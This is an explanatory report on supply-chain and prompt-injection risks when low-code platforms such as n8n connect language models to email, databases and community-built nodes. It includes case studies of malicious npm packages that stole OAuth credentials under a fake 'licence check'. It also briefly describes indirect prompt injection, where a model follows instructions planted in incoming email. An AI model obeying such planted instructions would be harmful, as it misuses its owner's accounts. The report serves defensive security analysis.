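# Community-built integrations that connect language models to email and data in low-code platforms: supply-chain and prompt-injection risks

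## How a low-code workflow connects a language model to email and data

A low-code automation platform lets people connect online services with little or no programming. Users arrange ready-made blocks on a screen and draw lines between them so that, for example, a new email adds a row to a spreadsheet and alerts a colleague. n8n, Zapier and Make, three of the best-known platforms, all let users add a large language model as a block to read incoming text, look up information and write answers.

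Outside developers write many of the blocks, which creates a supply-chain risk because whoever controls a block's code can misuse whatever its users have connected to it. Even if the code of every block is trustworthy, a language model that reads email from strangers may follow instructions in that email as if its owner had written them. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection. The damage from either attack depends largely on which accounts the blocks can use.

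### Workflows, nodes and agents

In n8n's *Key concept glossary*, a workflow is a collection of components, called nodes, that automates a process. Some nodes fetch or send data, some change it, and some determine which branch the run takes next. A trigger node starts the run when something happens, such as a message arriving. An integration is the code behind a node that connects to an outside service like Gmail. Zapier calls a workflow a Zap and Make calls it a scenario, but the structure is much the same across platforms.

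A workflow can use a language model in two ways. In what n8n calls a chain, the model does one job at a fixed point, such as sorting messages into complaints and billing questions, and the workflow then follows the connections drawn on the screen. In an agent node, the model chooses the next step. According to n8n's *AI Agent*, the owner connects a chat model and at least one tool, and the agent decides which tools to call.

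A tool is a function that the platform offers to the model with a name and a short description. The model uses the descriptions to choose a tool, then outputs the tool's name and inputs. The platform runs the tool and returns the result, and the model either calls another tool or finishes. Ordinary nodes can serve as tools. The list in n8n's *Tools AI Agent node* includes Gmail, the database program Postgres and plain web requests. ToolJet, another low-code platform, lets users attach any workflow node to an agent.

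Tools can also come from outside the platform. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard for connecting language models to tools and data, and an MCP server is a program that offers tools through MCP. An n8n agent node can call tools on someone else's MCP server. n8n can also act as an MCP server, letting outside programs such as Claude build and run workflows in n8n.

Zapier and Make host their own platforms. n8n is available as n8n Cloud, which the company hosts, and as a self-hosted version that customers install on their own machines. Each installation, called an instance, has its own users, workflows and stored passwords.

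### A support mailbox

For example, a small online shop might run n8n on its own server and use a model to answer customer email. A Gmail trigger node checks the support mailbox every few minutes and passes each new message to an agent node. The agent node sends the message to a commercial language model, along with the owner's standing instructions to find the customer and answer the question. The model has three tools. One searches the shop's Postgres customer database. Another gets a parcel's location from the courier. n8n has no built-in node for this courier, so the shop has installed a community node by an independent developer. The third tool sends a reply through Gmail, and the model fills in the recipient and the text.

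Suppose a customer emails to ask where their order is. The model searches the database for the sender's address, finds the order and its parcel number, queries the courier's service about the parcel, and sends a reply without anyone at the shop reading it first.

To do all this the workflow needs four credentials, n8n's word for stored login details:

| Credential | What it contains | What it opens |
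|---|---|---|
| Gmail | Client ID, client secret, OAuth tokens with their scopes | The support mailbox, for reading and for replying |
| Model provider | API key | Use of the language model at the shop's expense |
| Customer database | Server address, user name, password | Customer and order records |
| Courier | API key | The shop's shipments and their recipients |

An API key is a secret string that a program uses to identify itself to a service. The shop would not need its own key for the model if it moved to n8n Cloud, where the company sells credits for supported models. The database login in this example is the one the shop's website uses, so it can change records as well as read them.

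The Gmail entry uses OAuth, a standard that lets an account holder authorise a program without giving it the password. The shop's owner signs in at Google and approves a list of permissions, called scopes, and Google issues a token to n8n. One Gmail scope allows only sending, while another gives full access to the mailbox. *Scopes for Gmail connector cards*, a guide to a similar product from the identity company Okta, explains that an access token enables its "bearer" to perform the actions its scopes permit, so anyone who holds the token can use it.

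Workflows sometimes request broader OAuth scopes than they need. In *How to Restrict OAuth Scopes for Gmail in n8n to Only gmail.send*, a post on n8n's community forum, a user who needed Gmail only for sending reported that Google had also detected requests for reading, modifying and full access. The user suspected that n8n's handling of Gmail credentials was the cause. This is a single report, and the shop's workflow has to read mail anyway, but it suggests that owners may not know what access they have approved until they check.

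n8n keeps the four entries in its credential store, an encrypted part of its database. On its first run n8n generates a random encryption key and saves it in a configuration file, according to n8n's *Node types*, and only node types with specific access rights can use the credentials. A thief who copied the database alone would have nothing readable. One who took the configuration file as well could decrypt all four entries.

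n8n's *Create and edit credentials* describes the default setting as a "fixed" credential, which the workflow uses no matter who triggers it. (Enterprise customers can have OAuth credentials follow the person who runs the workflow.) Any stranger can start the shop's workflow by sending an email, and with a fixed credential, every step that follows runs with the shop's own access.

### Who writes the nodes

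The Gmail and Postgres nodes in the example are built in, which means n8n's own developers write and maintain them. Other nodes come from the company whose service they connect to. Zapier requires this for integrations in its public directory. Under its *Integration publishing requirements*, an integration's owner must be an employee, associate or contractor of the company behind the service, and at least one administrator must have an email address at that company's domain.

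A community integration, by contrast, is written by someone outside both the platform and the service. n8n divides these integrations into verified nodes, which it has checked against its published rules, and unverified nodes, which it has not. It lists verified community nodes and nodes from partner companies in a single catalogue, so users can tell from a node's listing there that n8n has vetted it, but not who wrote it. The shop's courier node is unverified.

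Make uses the same terms differently. It labels an app "verified" if the app has passed its review, whether Make's own staff or a user built it, and "community" if the app has not gone through that review. Community apps come from partners and trained power users. Make's *Frequently asked questions*, in answers dating from July 2023, describes a business review of each community app that normally takes two or three working days, with no technical or security review and no request for the source code.

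Custom code is code that users write for themselves, from a few lines inside a workflow to a complete integration for an in-house system. Users can also share it with others. On Zapier, an integration is private if it isn't in the public directory, but its owner can still invite up to 100 people by email and any number through a public link, according to Zapier's *Private vs public integrations*. Someone who uses such a link may be running a stranger's code that has never been through the publishing review.

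The platforms also differ in where this code runs. Developers who use Zapier's command-line kit upload the finished program to Zapier, and Make likewise hosts community apps itself. A community node on self-hosted n8n runs on the customer's machine, and n8n's *Risks* warns that the node has full access to that machine.

### How a community node reaches a user

A registry is a public catalogue from which developers download packages of code. The npm registry hosts JavaScript packages, and PyPI hosts Python packages. n8n's community nodes are npm packages, but software that runs beside a workflow, such as an MCP server written in Python, may well come from PyPI.

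To make a node available, its author follows a few conventions in n8n's *Building community nodes*. The package name begins with `n8n-nodes-` (an author's own prefix may come before it), the package includes the keyword `n8n-community-node-package`, and a file inside it lists the nodes and the credentials they use. The author then publishes the package to npm. None of these steps requires n8n's approval.

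An unverified node can go straight from npm to a self-hosted instance. The instance's owner or an administrator opens the settings page, follows a link to npm's search results for the keyword, then types the package name into n8n and ticks a box beside the sentence "I understand the risks of installing unverified code from a public source." If they don't specify a version, n8n installs the latest release. It installs later releases only when someone presses an update button. Administrators can also install packages from the command line or with a deployment script.

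Only the typed name determines whose code n8n installs, and names are easy to get slightly wrong. n8n's guide *GUI installation* spells the name of its own sample package both `n8n-node-storms` and `n8n-nodes-storms`.

Developers who want a package verified submit it to n8n, whose review can take up to four weeks. Since 1 May 2026, n8n has accepted only packages that the code-hosting service GitHub built and published automatically, with a provenance statement, which is a signed record of the package's source code and build system. Verified nodes appear in the panel where users pick nodes, on both n8n Cloud and self-hosted instances. An owner or administrator still has to install the node, but after that, according to n8n's *Install verified community nodes*, every member of the instance can use it.

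### The size of the catalogues

Zapier is the largest of the three by number of services. It says it has over 9,000 apps, while Make has more than 3,000. Zapier also reports nearly 8,000 partners and more than 3.4 million business customers, whose staff have created over 25 million Zaps.

n8n's numbers are smaller, and its community share has grown quickly. The company opened its cloud service to verified community nodes in May 2025 with around 25 of them, as reported in AlternativeTo's *n8n Cloud now supports community-built nodes with in-editor installation*. The catalogue on n8n's *Best community nodes and partner integrations* has since reached 855 entries, up from 762 in an earlier copy of the page from n8n. Most community packages are not in it. An independent tracker, n8n-stats' *Node Statistics*, counts about 5,300 of them, with 3.2 million npm downloads a week, against 195 nodes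 that n8n maintains itself. The two counts carry no dates and use different units (the catalogue often lists a trigger separately from its companion node), but on these figures n8n has vetted perhaps one community package in six.

### How often model output leads to action

*Characterizing Large Language Model Agentic Workflows* (Tang, Zhou and Chen, 2026) examines how people connect nodes in workflows that n8n users published as templates for others to copy. The researchers kept templates with at least one language-model component, dropped those with no working logic or fewer than two working nodes, and removed exact and near duplicates. That left 6,003 workflows containing 104,743 executable nodes. The model's most common main tasks were writing text (31.12% of workflows), extracting information (18.34%), and planning and agent work (16.64%).

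n8n can export a workflow as a file that records every node, setting and connection, and Tang and colleagues analysed these files without running anything. Starting from each language-model node, their program followed the connections forward for up to six steps. It noted whether it arrived at a node that acts on an outside service, by sending a message for instance, and what stood in between.

| What the program found | Workflows | Share |
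|---|---|---|
| Model output can reach an outside action through branching, parsing or checking | 2,509 | 41.80% |
| Model output can reach an outside action with no such step and no human approval | 1,592 | 26.52% |
| No path from the model to an outside action | 1,363 | 22.71% |
| Human approval on at least one path to an outside action | 167 | 2.78% |
| No traceable language-model node | 372 | 6.20% |

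The top two rows add up to the study's headline figure of 68.32%. Model output can also lead to outside actions in the 167 workflows with an approval step, which brings the total share to about 71%.

A path through "logic" is not necessarily guarded. Tang and colleagues examined an invoice workflow in which code repairs the model's output, looks for duplicates and compares the result with existing records, sending ambiguous cases to a person. They concluded that these checks mainly catch malformed or inconsistent output, and that a well-formed answer with the wrong content could pass. The approval figure also needs careful reading, because a workflow counted towards it if just one path included approval, even if other paths had none. The program detected approval only by particular node types and phrases, so it may have missed some.

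"Outside action" is a broad term too. One template in the collection checks Gmail every 15 minutes, sorts the messages and saves suggested replies as drafts. A person still has to press send, but the Gmail node that saves the draft is acting on an outside service. The count may also miss some outside actions, because Tang and colleagues treat the links between an agent and its tools as configuration, separate from the ordinary flow of execution that the program traced. An agent like the shop's, which sends its replies through an attached tool, could therefore be counted among the 22.71% with no path to an outside action.

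They checked 200 workflows by hand and found that the program had read the paths correctly. The files cannot show which branches real messages take, what the model writes, or what access the stored credentials give. Public templates also tend to be tutorials and demonstrations, and many companies keep their working automations private. A company may add an approval step that the template's author left out for simplicity, or remove one because it slows replies.

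## What an installed integration can reach

The courier node in the shop's workflow sends an API key with every parcel query. The courier's service checks the key and treats the request as the shop's, even if the node's author added the request without the shop owner's knowledge. This is called delegated access, where an integration acts with the authority of the user who connected it. The node's author therefore doesn't need an account with the courier.

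The arrangement is older than language models. *Decoupled-IFTTT* (2017) examined If This Then That (IFTTT), a consumer service that links online accounts and household devices. IFTTT held OAuth tokens that gave it access on its users' behalf, and the researchers concluded that attackers could misuse those tokens to manipulate data and devices as they liked.

n8n has recently tied delegated access more closely to individual people. Since version 2.46, released in October 2026, every workflow run acts as a particular person and can use only the credentials open to that person, according to n8n's *Changelog*. A colleague at the shop who has no access to the Gmail credential cannot run or publish a workflow with it. But the rule takes no account of who wrote the nodes. If the owner may use the courier key, so may the courier node in the owner's workflow, whatever its code does with it.

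### From the form to the node

*n8mare on auth street* (Raj and Plate, 2026) analyses one of the packages that thieves published in January 2026 and traces how n8n handles a credential. The platform would handle the courier key the same way.

The owner enters the key in a form defined in the node's package, so the node's author chooses which fields the owner sees. When the owner presses Save, n8n checks that the required fields are present and correctly formatted, encrypts the contents with AES-256, a standard cipher, and writes the result to its database. The workflow keeps only an ID that points to the encrypted entry.

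The courier node's code retrieves its credential only when a customer's email has started a run and the model requests a parcel's location. The code calls a standard n8n function, and n8n looks up the ID, fetches the encrypted entry, decrypts it with the master key and returns the readable contents. The node then puts the decrypted key into its request to the courier.

n8n has to decrypt the key at some point, because the courier would reject an encrypted one. Encryption in storage is therefore no protection against the node, since the node is the party for which n8n decrypts the entry.

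An OAuth credential gives the node longer-lasting access than a single access token does. Google's access tokens usually expire after about an hour, but the Google Ads credential that Raj and Plate followed also held a client ID, a client secret and a refresh token, which together let a program obtain new access tokens. Someone with a copy of the credential could keep using the account from another computer until the owner revoked access.

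### What the node was given, and what it can take

The courier node receives the one credential the owner assigned to it and whatever data the workflow passes to it. In the shop's workflow, that data is a parcel number that the model fills in. In a workflow with fixed steps, it might be the customer's whole record, if an earlier node passes that on.

The node's code can reach much further than this. The operating system generally grants permissions to a running program as a whole. Community nodes run inside n8n with the same access as n8n, and Raj and Plate found no isolation between the nodes and n8n. A node can read and write files, contact any address on the internet, and read environment variables, which are settings a program receives when it starts and often include passwords.

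n8n doesn't dispute this. It concedes in its documentation that a community node "can do anything, including malicious actions", and that any community node in use has access to workflow data. It also warns of a more ordinary problem: an author can release a version that breaks every workflow using the node.

This means the courier node can get all four of the shop's credentials. n8n has to read both the database and the file with the encryption key, so the node can read them too. n8n's limits on which node types may use credentials don't stop code that opens the files directly. The node used in the January thefts didn't need to open them, because it requested the credential that users had typed into its form.

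### What n8n has changed

n8n could once run each workflow execution in a separate process. n8n's *v1.0 migration guide* made the main process the default and deprecated the alternative, on the grounds that it complicated the code for marginal benefit. It would have been a weak barrier against a hostile node anyway, because each of those processes still had to decrypt credentials.

n8n's *v2.0 Breaking changes* lists several defaults that version 2.0 tightened. The Code node, where users write their own scripts, lost access to environment variables. The nodes that read and write files can now open only one folder, and n8n switched off the node that runs system commands. These limits apply to n8n's own nodes, but a community node contains its own code, which can open a file without going through n8n's file nodes. n8n also now requires that only the configuration file's owner can read it, but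 on a normal installation that owner is the account that runs both n8n and the community node.

The largest change in 2.0 was running all Code node scripts in task runners, which are separate processes that execute a script and return the result. n8n's *Set up task runners* describes two modes. In internal mode, n8n starts the runner itself under the same user account. The company calls this "insecure by design", because a script that escapes the runner's sandbox has the same access as n8n. In external mode, the runner has its own container, a sealed-off environment with separate files and processes. n8n recommends external mode for any instance that holds sensitive data and has deprecated internal mode from version 3.0.

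n8n describes task runners as "the only isolation layer between user-provided code and n8n", but its documentation applies them to the Code node and not to community nodes. With external mode switched on, JavaScript that the shop's owner wrote in a Code node would run in a separate container. The courier node, written by a stranger, would still run in n8n's own container, where the encryption key is held.

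n8n's *v3.0 Breaking changes* explains that version 3.0 turns off the setting that allows unverified community packages by default. Owners can't install new ones from npm, and those they already have stop loading. The beta came out on 27 October 2026, as Münch reported in *Preparing n8n for v3* (2026), and n8n now lists 3.4.4 as the current stable version. When the shop upgrades, its courier node will stop working. The owner can then find a verified replacement, or turn the setting back on and be as exposed as before.

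Two other changes in 3.0 offer limited protection. Self-hosted n8n now has to run in a container, usually with Docker. This can keep a hostile node away from unrelated files on the server, but n8n still needs its database and encryption key inside the container. Version 3.0 also turns on encryption key rotation, which lets administrators replace the key that protects stored data. However, n8n must still be able to decrypt credentials during a run, and a new key does not cancel a Gmail token that someone has already copied.

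### Where other platforms run third-party code

| Platform | Where the code runs | What it can reach besides its own credentials |
|---|---|---|
| n8n, self-hosted | In n8n's process, on the customer's server | Every stored credential, plus the files and network open to n8n |
| Node-RED | In Node-RED's process, usually on the user's machine | Everything open to the account that runs Node-RED |
| Zapier | On Zapier's servers | Not the customer's machine; code steps in one account can share an environment |
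| Make | On Make's servers | Not the customer's machine |
| Dify, self-hosted | In a separate plugin service | Whatever is open to that service |
| Power Platform | On Microsoft's servers | Not the customer's machine |
| Local MCP server | On the user's computer | Usually the user's own files and network |
| Remote MCP server | On its operator's server | What the client sends to it |

Node-RED, an open-source tool for connecting devices and online services, is the closest to n8n. In the forum thread *On the safety of installing contributed nodes*, one respondent explained that the project does not vet the contributed nodes in its catalogue. The original poster ran Node-RED on a Raspberry Pi, a small hobby computer, under an account that could run administrator commands without a password. They concluded that any installed node effectively had full control of the machine.

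According to the thread, an npm package can also run a script during installation, before anyone has added the node to a workflow. npm version 12, released in July 2026, removes much of this risk by running dependencies' install scripts only if the user has allowed them, according to GitHub's *npm install-time security and GAT bypass2fa deprecation* (2026). The change doesn't affect what a node does once Node-RED or n8n loads it.

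Zapier runs customers' code steps on AWS Lambda, an Amazon service that executes short pieces of code in containers. *Weird Machine Compositors* (Cohen and Fogel, 2026) compares this with n8n, the internal-tools builder Retool and the data-pipeline program Airflow, which all evaluate users' formulas in the same process that holds the encryption key. The paper lists Zapier's Lambda environment as shared within an account, so data could conceivably leak between one customer's workflows, but a leak to another customer would have to cross a container boundary.

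The remaining hosted platforms give third-party authors less freedom to run code. A Make app mostly describes requests, which Make's servers send. Microsoft Power Platform, a family of low-code business tools, likewise bases a custom connector on a formal description of an outside service, with an optional script that runs on Microsoft's servers. Dify, an open-source platform for building applications on language models, introduced plugins in 2025 that run under a service separate from the main application.

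MCP servers can have any level of access in the table. A local server is a program that the user starts on their computer, and it normally has the user's permissions, much like a community node on a self-hosted n8n. A remote server runs on someone else's machine and cannot open the user's files, but it receives every request the model sends it and may hold tokens for the accounts it connects to. Its operator can also change the code at any time without the user installing anything.

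Hosting protects the customer's machine and, if the platform separates integrations properly, the customer's other credentials. It gives much less protection to the credential the owner hands over. A third-party integration that receives a Gmail token on a hosted platform can misuse it just as a community node can. A platform can reduce this risk by attaching the token to outgoing requests itself, so that the integration never receives it, although the integration would still control what is requested.

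### Isolation and the SandTrap study

Isolation means running code where it can reach only what the platform passes to it. A separate machine or container enforces this from outside. A language-level sandbox tries to enforce it within one process by intercepting what the code attempts. In *SandTrap*, Ahmadpanah, Hedin and colleagues (2021) tested how well IFTTT, Zapier and Node-RED isolated apps written by malicious authors. They did this several years before these platforms became popular for running language models.

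IFTTT fared worst. It lets app authors include short scripts, called filter code, and ran scripts from different users in one shared environment that persisted for up to 30 minutes. The researchers broke out of the sandbox and showed that a malicious author could collect data from other people's apps, even if those people had installed only harmless ones. They confirmed this with mock data on a copy of IFTTT's system. IFTTT called the flaw critical and patched it within days, but the researchers bypassed the patch. IFTTT then added another sandbox, and the researchers later found a way to interfere with other users' apps from inside it.

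Zapier isolated its customers from one another, but on a test account, a workflow with no access to Dropbox took new Dropbox files from another workflow on the same account. Zapier confirmed that it reused environments for each user and found a caching bug as a result. The test involved code steps that users add themselves, and in 2021 Zapier customers could not publish workflows containing them. The test therefore provides little evidence about the integrations in Zapier's directory.

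Node-RED did little to isolate nodes, so a malicious one could take over the whole platform and, through it, the user's system. It could also abuse its assigned task, for instance by sending a copy of each email to a second address. Ahmadpanah and colleagues collected 2,122 packages containing 5,316 nodes. They classified 408 node definitions from the top 100 packages by the sensitivity of what each handles. From this, they estimated that privacy violations were possible in 70.40% of flows (Node-RED's term for workflows) and tampering in 76.46%. The researchers did not count nodes that actually did harm.

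They then built SandTrap, a monitor that runs an app's code in its own JavaScript context and checks everything that passes between the app and the platform. By default, it blocks anything its policy does not mention. A policy can block a whole software module, such as the one for reading files, or allow only some of its functions. It can also restrict the values an app uses, for example by letting an email node send only to the recipient the user specified. SandTrap can therefore limit what a node does even with access it legitimately holds. Other rules cover data that nodes share with one another. Without such a rule, any node in a published flow for managing water tanks could have altered the stored water levels that determine when the pumps run.

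The researchers tested SandTrap on 25 harmless and 25 harmful scripts for IFTTT, and on ten of each for Zapier and for Node-RED. It allowed all the harmless ones and blocked all the harmful ones. The average delay was 4.10 milliseconds on IFTTT and 4.87 on Zapier. On Node-RED it stayed below 100 milliseconds including loading, and below three once the nodes had loaded. The policies were a bigger burden, averaging 185 lines for IFTTT, 260 for Zapier and 2,650 for Node-RED. SandTrap can draft a policy by watching an app run, but someone still has to correct each draft, which is a lot of work for thousands of community nodes. The same team wrote the policies and chose the attacks, so the perfect score shows that the method can work, but not how well it would withstand an attacker who had studied it.

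Platforms have only partly adopted the idea. During the study, IFTTT adopted vm2, an open-source sandbox of the general type the researchers had recommended. Its maintainers abandoned vm2 in 2023 after repeated escapes, and Cohen and Fogel report that it had returned by 2026 and that researchers had already broken it again. n8n's task runners isolate users' scripts more strongly, at least in external mode, but its community nodes still have full access to the machine, whereas SandTrap refuses access by default. Chalmers' *Trigger-Action Platforms* describes TAPShield, a later academic system that combines sandboxes such as vm2 and SandTrap with a protected area of the processor, so that even the platform's operator can't read users' data.

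### Is review the main barrier?

n8n's decision to block unverified packages by default fits a simple argument. A community node runs in the same process as the keys. Within one process, nothing reliably stops a piece of code from taking what the process holds. A theft can be over within a single run, before anyone notices. Installation is therefore the last good opportunity to keep a malicious node out, and review before installation is the main barrier.

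Community nodes on self-hosted n8n and nodes in Node-RED share a process with the platform, but a remote MCP server does not. n8n has already moved users' scripts out of its main process and could try the same with community nodes. Each node would still need its own credential, so the courier node could still leak the courier key, but it could not reach the Gmail token or the database password.

There is good evidence that sandboxes within a process are unreliable, though most of it concerns sandboxes that block a list of forbidden operations. Researchers escaped n8n's expression sandbox, which confines the formulas users type into node fields, several times in 2025 and 2026, and n8n patched it each time. Cohen and Fogel argue that any sandbox of this type will keep failing because the programming language keeps gaining features that the list does not cover. They recommend a short list of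 permitted operations instead. SandTrap works this way, but it has not faced years of attack as vm2 has.

The claim that a theft is over before anyone can act is the weakest of the three. Copying a key takes moments, but the thief still has to get it out of n8n and find a use for it. Raj and Plate recommend monitoring n8n's outbound traffic and connecting n8n to separate accounts with few privileges. A firewall that let the shop's n8n contact only Google, the model provider and the courier would stop a node from sending data to its author's server, but a node that could send mail from the shop's account might still get around it.

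*Decoupled-IFTTT* goes further by proposing a design in which the cloud platform never holds general-purpose tokens. Each token works for only one recipe, IFTTT's old word for a workflow, and the receiving service accepts it only with proof that the recipe ran correctly on a genuine trigger. Even an attacker who controlled the entire platform could not use it to perform unauthorised actions. In the paper's tests, the design added 15 milliseconds per run and cut throughput by 2.5% with 2,000 triggers running at once. But the receiving services have to support these tokens, so the shop cannot adopt the design unless Google and the courier do.

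The argument therefore holds for unverified nodes on self-hosted n8n as of late 2026, mostly because n8n has no other safeguard against them. It is not evidence that review is good at catching malicious code, and a review covers only the version the reviewer saw.

### Two versions of the shop's mail access

If the courier node is malicious and copies the shop's Gmail entry from the credential store, the attacker gets only the access that the owner approved, because Google enforces the scopes on its own servers.

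In one version of the workflow, the owner has approved only read access. The agent can't reply to customers, so it writes suggested answers into a table and a member of staff sends them. With the read-only token, the thief can read every message in the mailbox, including attachments and mail from years before the shop installed n8n. If the shop uses this address to recover its passwords, the thief can also read reset links and login codes, which may give access to other accounts. But the thief can't use the token to delete messages or mark them as read, so an unexpected reset message would stay in the inbox, where staff might see it.

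In the other version, the owner has approved reading and sending, and the agent replies by itself as in the original example. The thief can write to customers from the shop's real address. A message asking for payment could quote a genuine order number and continue an existing conversation. The customer's mail program would have no technical reason to flag it, because Google sent it from the shop's account. Copies would appear in the Sent folder, and the thief could not remove them with only the separate scopes for reading and sending. The broader scope for modifying mail, which one n8n user found among the requests Google detected, would let the thief move them to the bin.

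Choosing the narrower Gmail scope does not reduce the access that the other three credentials give. The thief could still use the database login to read and change every customer record.

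## Packages published to steal credentials

A stranger may end up with the shop's courier key even if the node's author didn't publish the node to steal it. The author may have been careless, for instance by writing the key to a log file that other people can read, which an honest author would normally fix once someone reported it. Or the author may have turned on existing users, as with postmark-mcp, an MCP server for email that began copying messages to its author in 2025. Someone else may have taken over the project and published a harmful version in the author's name. Microsoft (2026) reports that two harmful versions of Axios, a JavaScript library with over 70 million weekly downloads, were published this way on npm on 31 March 2026, and blames a North Korean state group.

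Pinning a package to an exact version stops new releases from installing automatically, which protected Axios users who stayed on an earlier release. It doesn't help when a package has been malicious since its first release, because there is no safe version to pin. The user's best chance of avoiding theft is to recognise the package as malicious before installing it.

### The fake Google Ads node

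The best-documented case among n8n users is the campaign that Raj and Plate, researchers at the security company Endor Labs, reported on 9 January 2026. According to the security news site The Hacker News, it was the first supply-chain attack aimed explicitly at n8n.

The central package was called `n8n-nodes-hfgjf-irtuinvcm-lasdqewriit`. Like other unverified nodes, it reached npm without n8n's approval. Once installed, it added a node labelled "Google Ads" to the panel where users pick nodes. Raj and Plate found that users could not tell this node from an official one in the panel. When a user added it to a workflow, a form for connecting an advertising account asked for the usual Google details and also for a "License Key".

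The theft happened when the workflow ran, not when the user saved the form. n8n decrypted the credential for the node, and the node sent all of it to the author's server, along with the computer's name and the hardware address of its network card. The code labelled this transfer a licence check, which gave a plausible reason for both the extra field and the outgoing request. Anyone who tested the package only by installing it and looking through the form would have seen no theft.

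The package's author was not especially skilled. The code was only lightly scrambled, and the package included source maps, files that let developers trace compressed code back to the original. Raj and Plate used them to reconstruct the program. The package's npm page also had warning signs, with no clear description and 32 versions published in a short time.

Neither Raj and Plate nor The Hacker News explains how the author expected anyone to find a package with such a name. A victim would presumably have copied the name from npm's search results or from someone's instructions.

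### Eight packages or nine

Raj and Plate list nine malicious packages, while The Hacker News counted eight because it at first put the package whose name ends in "official" in a separate group of four. Those four shared authors with the eight but had no clear purpose. Endor Labs later told the site that the other three were benign but that this package was malicious and belonged to the same campaign, so nine is the better figure.

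The table combines Raj and Plate's weekly downloads and npm statuses with The Hacker News's total downloads. All the names begin with `n8n-nodes-`.

| Package | Versions listed | Weekly downloads | Total downloads | Status on npm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `hfgjf-irtuinvcm-lasdqewriit` | 14 | 3,498 | 4,241 | Placeholder |
| `gg-udhasudsh-hgjkhg-official` | 26 | 3,150 | 2,863 | Available |
| `ggdv-hdfvcnnje-uyrokvbkl` | 16 | 1,557 | 1,657 | Placeholder |
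| `vbmkajdsa-uehfitvv-ueqjhhhksdlkkmz` | 5 | 450 | 1,493 | Placeholder |
| `performance-metrics` | 5 | 96 | 752 | Placeholder |
| `gasdhgfuy-rejerw-ytjsadx` | 77 | 80 | 8,385 | Deprecated |
| `danev` | 17 | Unknown | 5,525 | Removed |
| `rooyai-model` | 10 | Unknown | 1,731 | Removed |
| `zalo-vietts` | Not stated | Unknown | 4,241 | Removed |

The "official" package's weekly figure is higher than its total, probably because Raj and Plate took their count later. They analysed only the Google Ads package in detail, so there is less public evidence about what the other eight did. For some packages, the first version they list has a later number, such as 3.0.1 for `zalo-vietts`. Some of these packages may have had harmless earlier releases, although developers can start numbering wherever they like.

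A placeholder is an empty package that npm puts in place of a malicious one, which also stops anyone from reusing the name. "Deprecated" normally means only that npm shows a warning during installation. The Hacker News, however, reported that all eight packages it originally listed were no longer available.

The campaign continued after the report through the ninth package. Endor Labs detected versions of it from the evening of 9 January until 12 January, and The Hacker News found one that was three hours old. On 13 January Raj and Plate added a note that the package was still available. Taking a package off npm stops new installations, but it doesn't delete the node from n8n instances that already have it or revoke stolen tokens.

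Automated scanning was unreliable for the four unclear packages. A scanner from the security company ReversingLabs found no problems in the "official" package, which turned out to be malicious. It also flagged `n8n-nodes-zl-vietts`, a package Endor Labs judged benign, for containing a component with a history of malware.

### What download counts measure

npm counts a download whenever its servers send out a package file, no matter who or what requested it, so a figure of 3,498 weekly downloads does not imply thousands of victims. Mirrors, which keep copies of the registry, and security companies' scanners fetch new packages automatically, and every new version can set off another round of downloads. The package with 77 versions had the highest download total of the nine, but only 80 downloads in the week that Raj and Plate recorded.

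The benign packages mentioned in The Hacker News give a rough idea of this background traffic. `n8n-nodes-danev-test-project` had 1,259 downloads, though few people besides its author probably had a reason to install a test project. `n8n-nodes-zl-vietts` had 6,357, and only one of the nine malicious packages had more.

Publishers can also inflate download counts. Safety's *Russian Hackers Manipulate npm to Make Realistic Packages* (2025) describes ten malicious npm packages whose publishers manipulated npm's statistics so that the packages appeared to have millions of downloads. Users who trust packages with high download counts would have found these reassuring.

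Genuine n8n users who downloaded the package still had to enter working Google Ads credentials and run the workflow before the credentials could be stolen. The download count can also understate installations, because a company that keeps its own copy of a package may install it on many machines after a single download. Based on this count alone, the number of people who lost credentials could be anywhere from zero to a substantial share of the downloads.

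Raj and Plate write that the package "tricked developers into entering OAuth credentials", but neither they nor The Hacker News identify anyone whose credentials reached the package's author. The absence of a confirmed victim is only weak evidence that nobody lost anything, because a victim would have seen an ordinary node using the credential they had given it, and might never have connected later misuse of the advertising account with n8n.

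### Later packages aimed at n8n

OSV, a public database of security problems in open-source software, recorded at least eleven more malicious n8n packages between January and September 2026. Many of the reports come from Amazon Inspector, a security scanning service.

OSV's *MAL-2026-540* (2026) covers another package with a random name, which is not among Endor's nine. OSV published the entry on 27 January, at the same moment as *MAL-2026-538* (2026), which covers the package with 77 versions that Endor Labs had identified 18 days earlier. The packages in OSV's *MAL-2026-1454* (2026) and *MAL-2026-1470* (2026), both from mid-March, have more believable names, `n8n-nodes-text-helpers` and `n8n-nodes-json-helper`. These two entries give little detail about the code, but they advise treating any computer with either package as fully compromised.

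The July entries describe a different method from January's. The package in OSV's *MAL-2026-10774* (2026), `n8n-nodes-api-finder`, contains a harmless node, but loading the package gives an outsider control of the machine. OSV's *MAL-2026-11006* (2026), published five days later, describes `n8n-nodes-utils-helper`, whose node is an empty stub and which also runs harmful code when loaded. Neither attack requires the owner to fill in a form or run a workflow.

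Three more packages have OSV numbers that directly follow the one for `n8n-nodes-api-finder`. The threat-intelligence service OffSeq lists them with advice for anyone who installed them. Its *Malicious code in n8n-nodes-final-mile (npm)* tells users to look for unauthorised login keys that would let an intruder return. *Malicious code in n8n-nodes-probe (npm)* (2026) recommends restricting the machine's outgoing connections. The package in *Malicious code in n8n-nodes-devops-utils (npm)* could spread damage the furthest because it also endangers any server clusters the machine can reach.

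According to OffSeq's *Malicious code in n8n-nodes-moonlet-helpers (npm)* (2026), this September package has no working node and runs its code during installation, before n8n loads it. It downloads a program from a server its author chose and leaves it running in the background. The package does not check what it has downloaded, so the author can replace the program without publishing a new version. npm 12 blocks installation scripts by default, which would stop this package but not `n8n-nodes-api-finder`, whose code runs after installation.

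These packages would be worse for the shop than the fake Google Ads node, because an intruder who controls the machine can take all four credentials without imitating any of the services.

### The package that called itself a security test

`n8n-nodes-security-test-poc` is harder to classify. The "poc" in its name stands for proof of concept, a demonstration that an attack would work. OSV's *MAL-2026-6071* (2026), published on 17 June, describes a node that works on servers rented from Amazon's cloud service, AWS. When a workflow runs the node, it collects the server's cloud credentials and any AWS passwords or keys in the environment variables.

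However, the node doesn't send any of this to its author. It puts the credentials in the workflow's output, which the platform typically saves. The package also includes a script that collects details about the machine and sends them to another organisation's n8n server, using a login token for that server. npm doesn't run the script automatically, but everyone who downloads the package receives that token.

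OSV lists the package as malicious, calling it an "attack artifact regardless of the author's stated PoC framing". A demonstration could have shown that the credentials were within reach without copying them into a log that colleagues might read, or handing out someone else's login token. In the author's defence, the package is named as a test, the stolen credentials stay in the user's own workflow, and security researchers often publish demonstrations of attacks.

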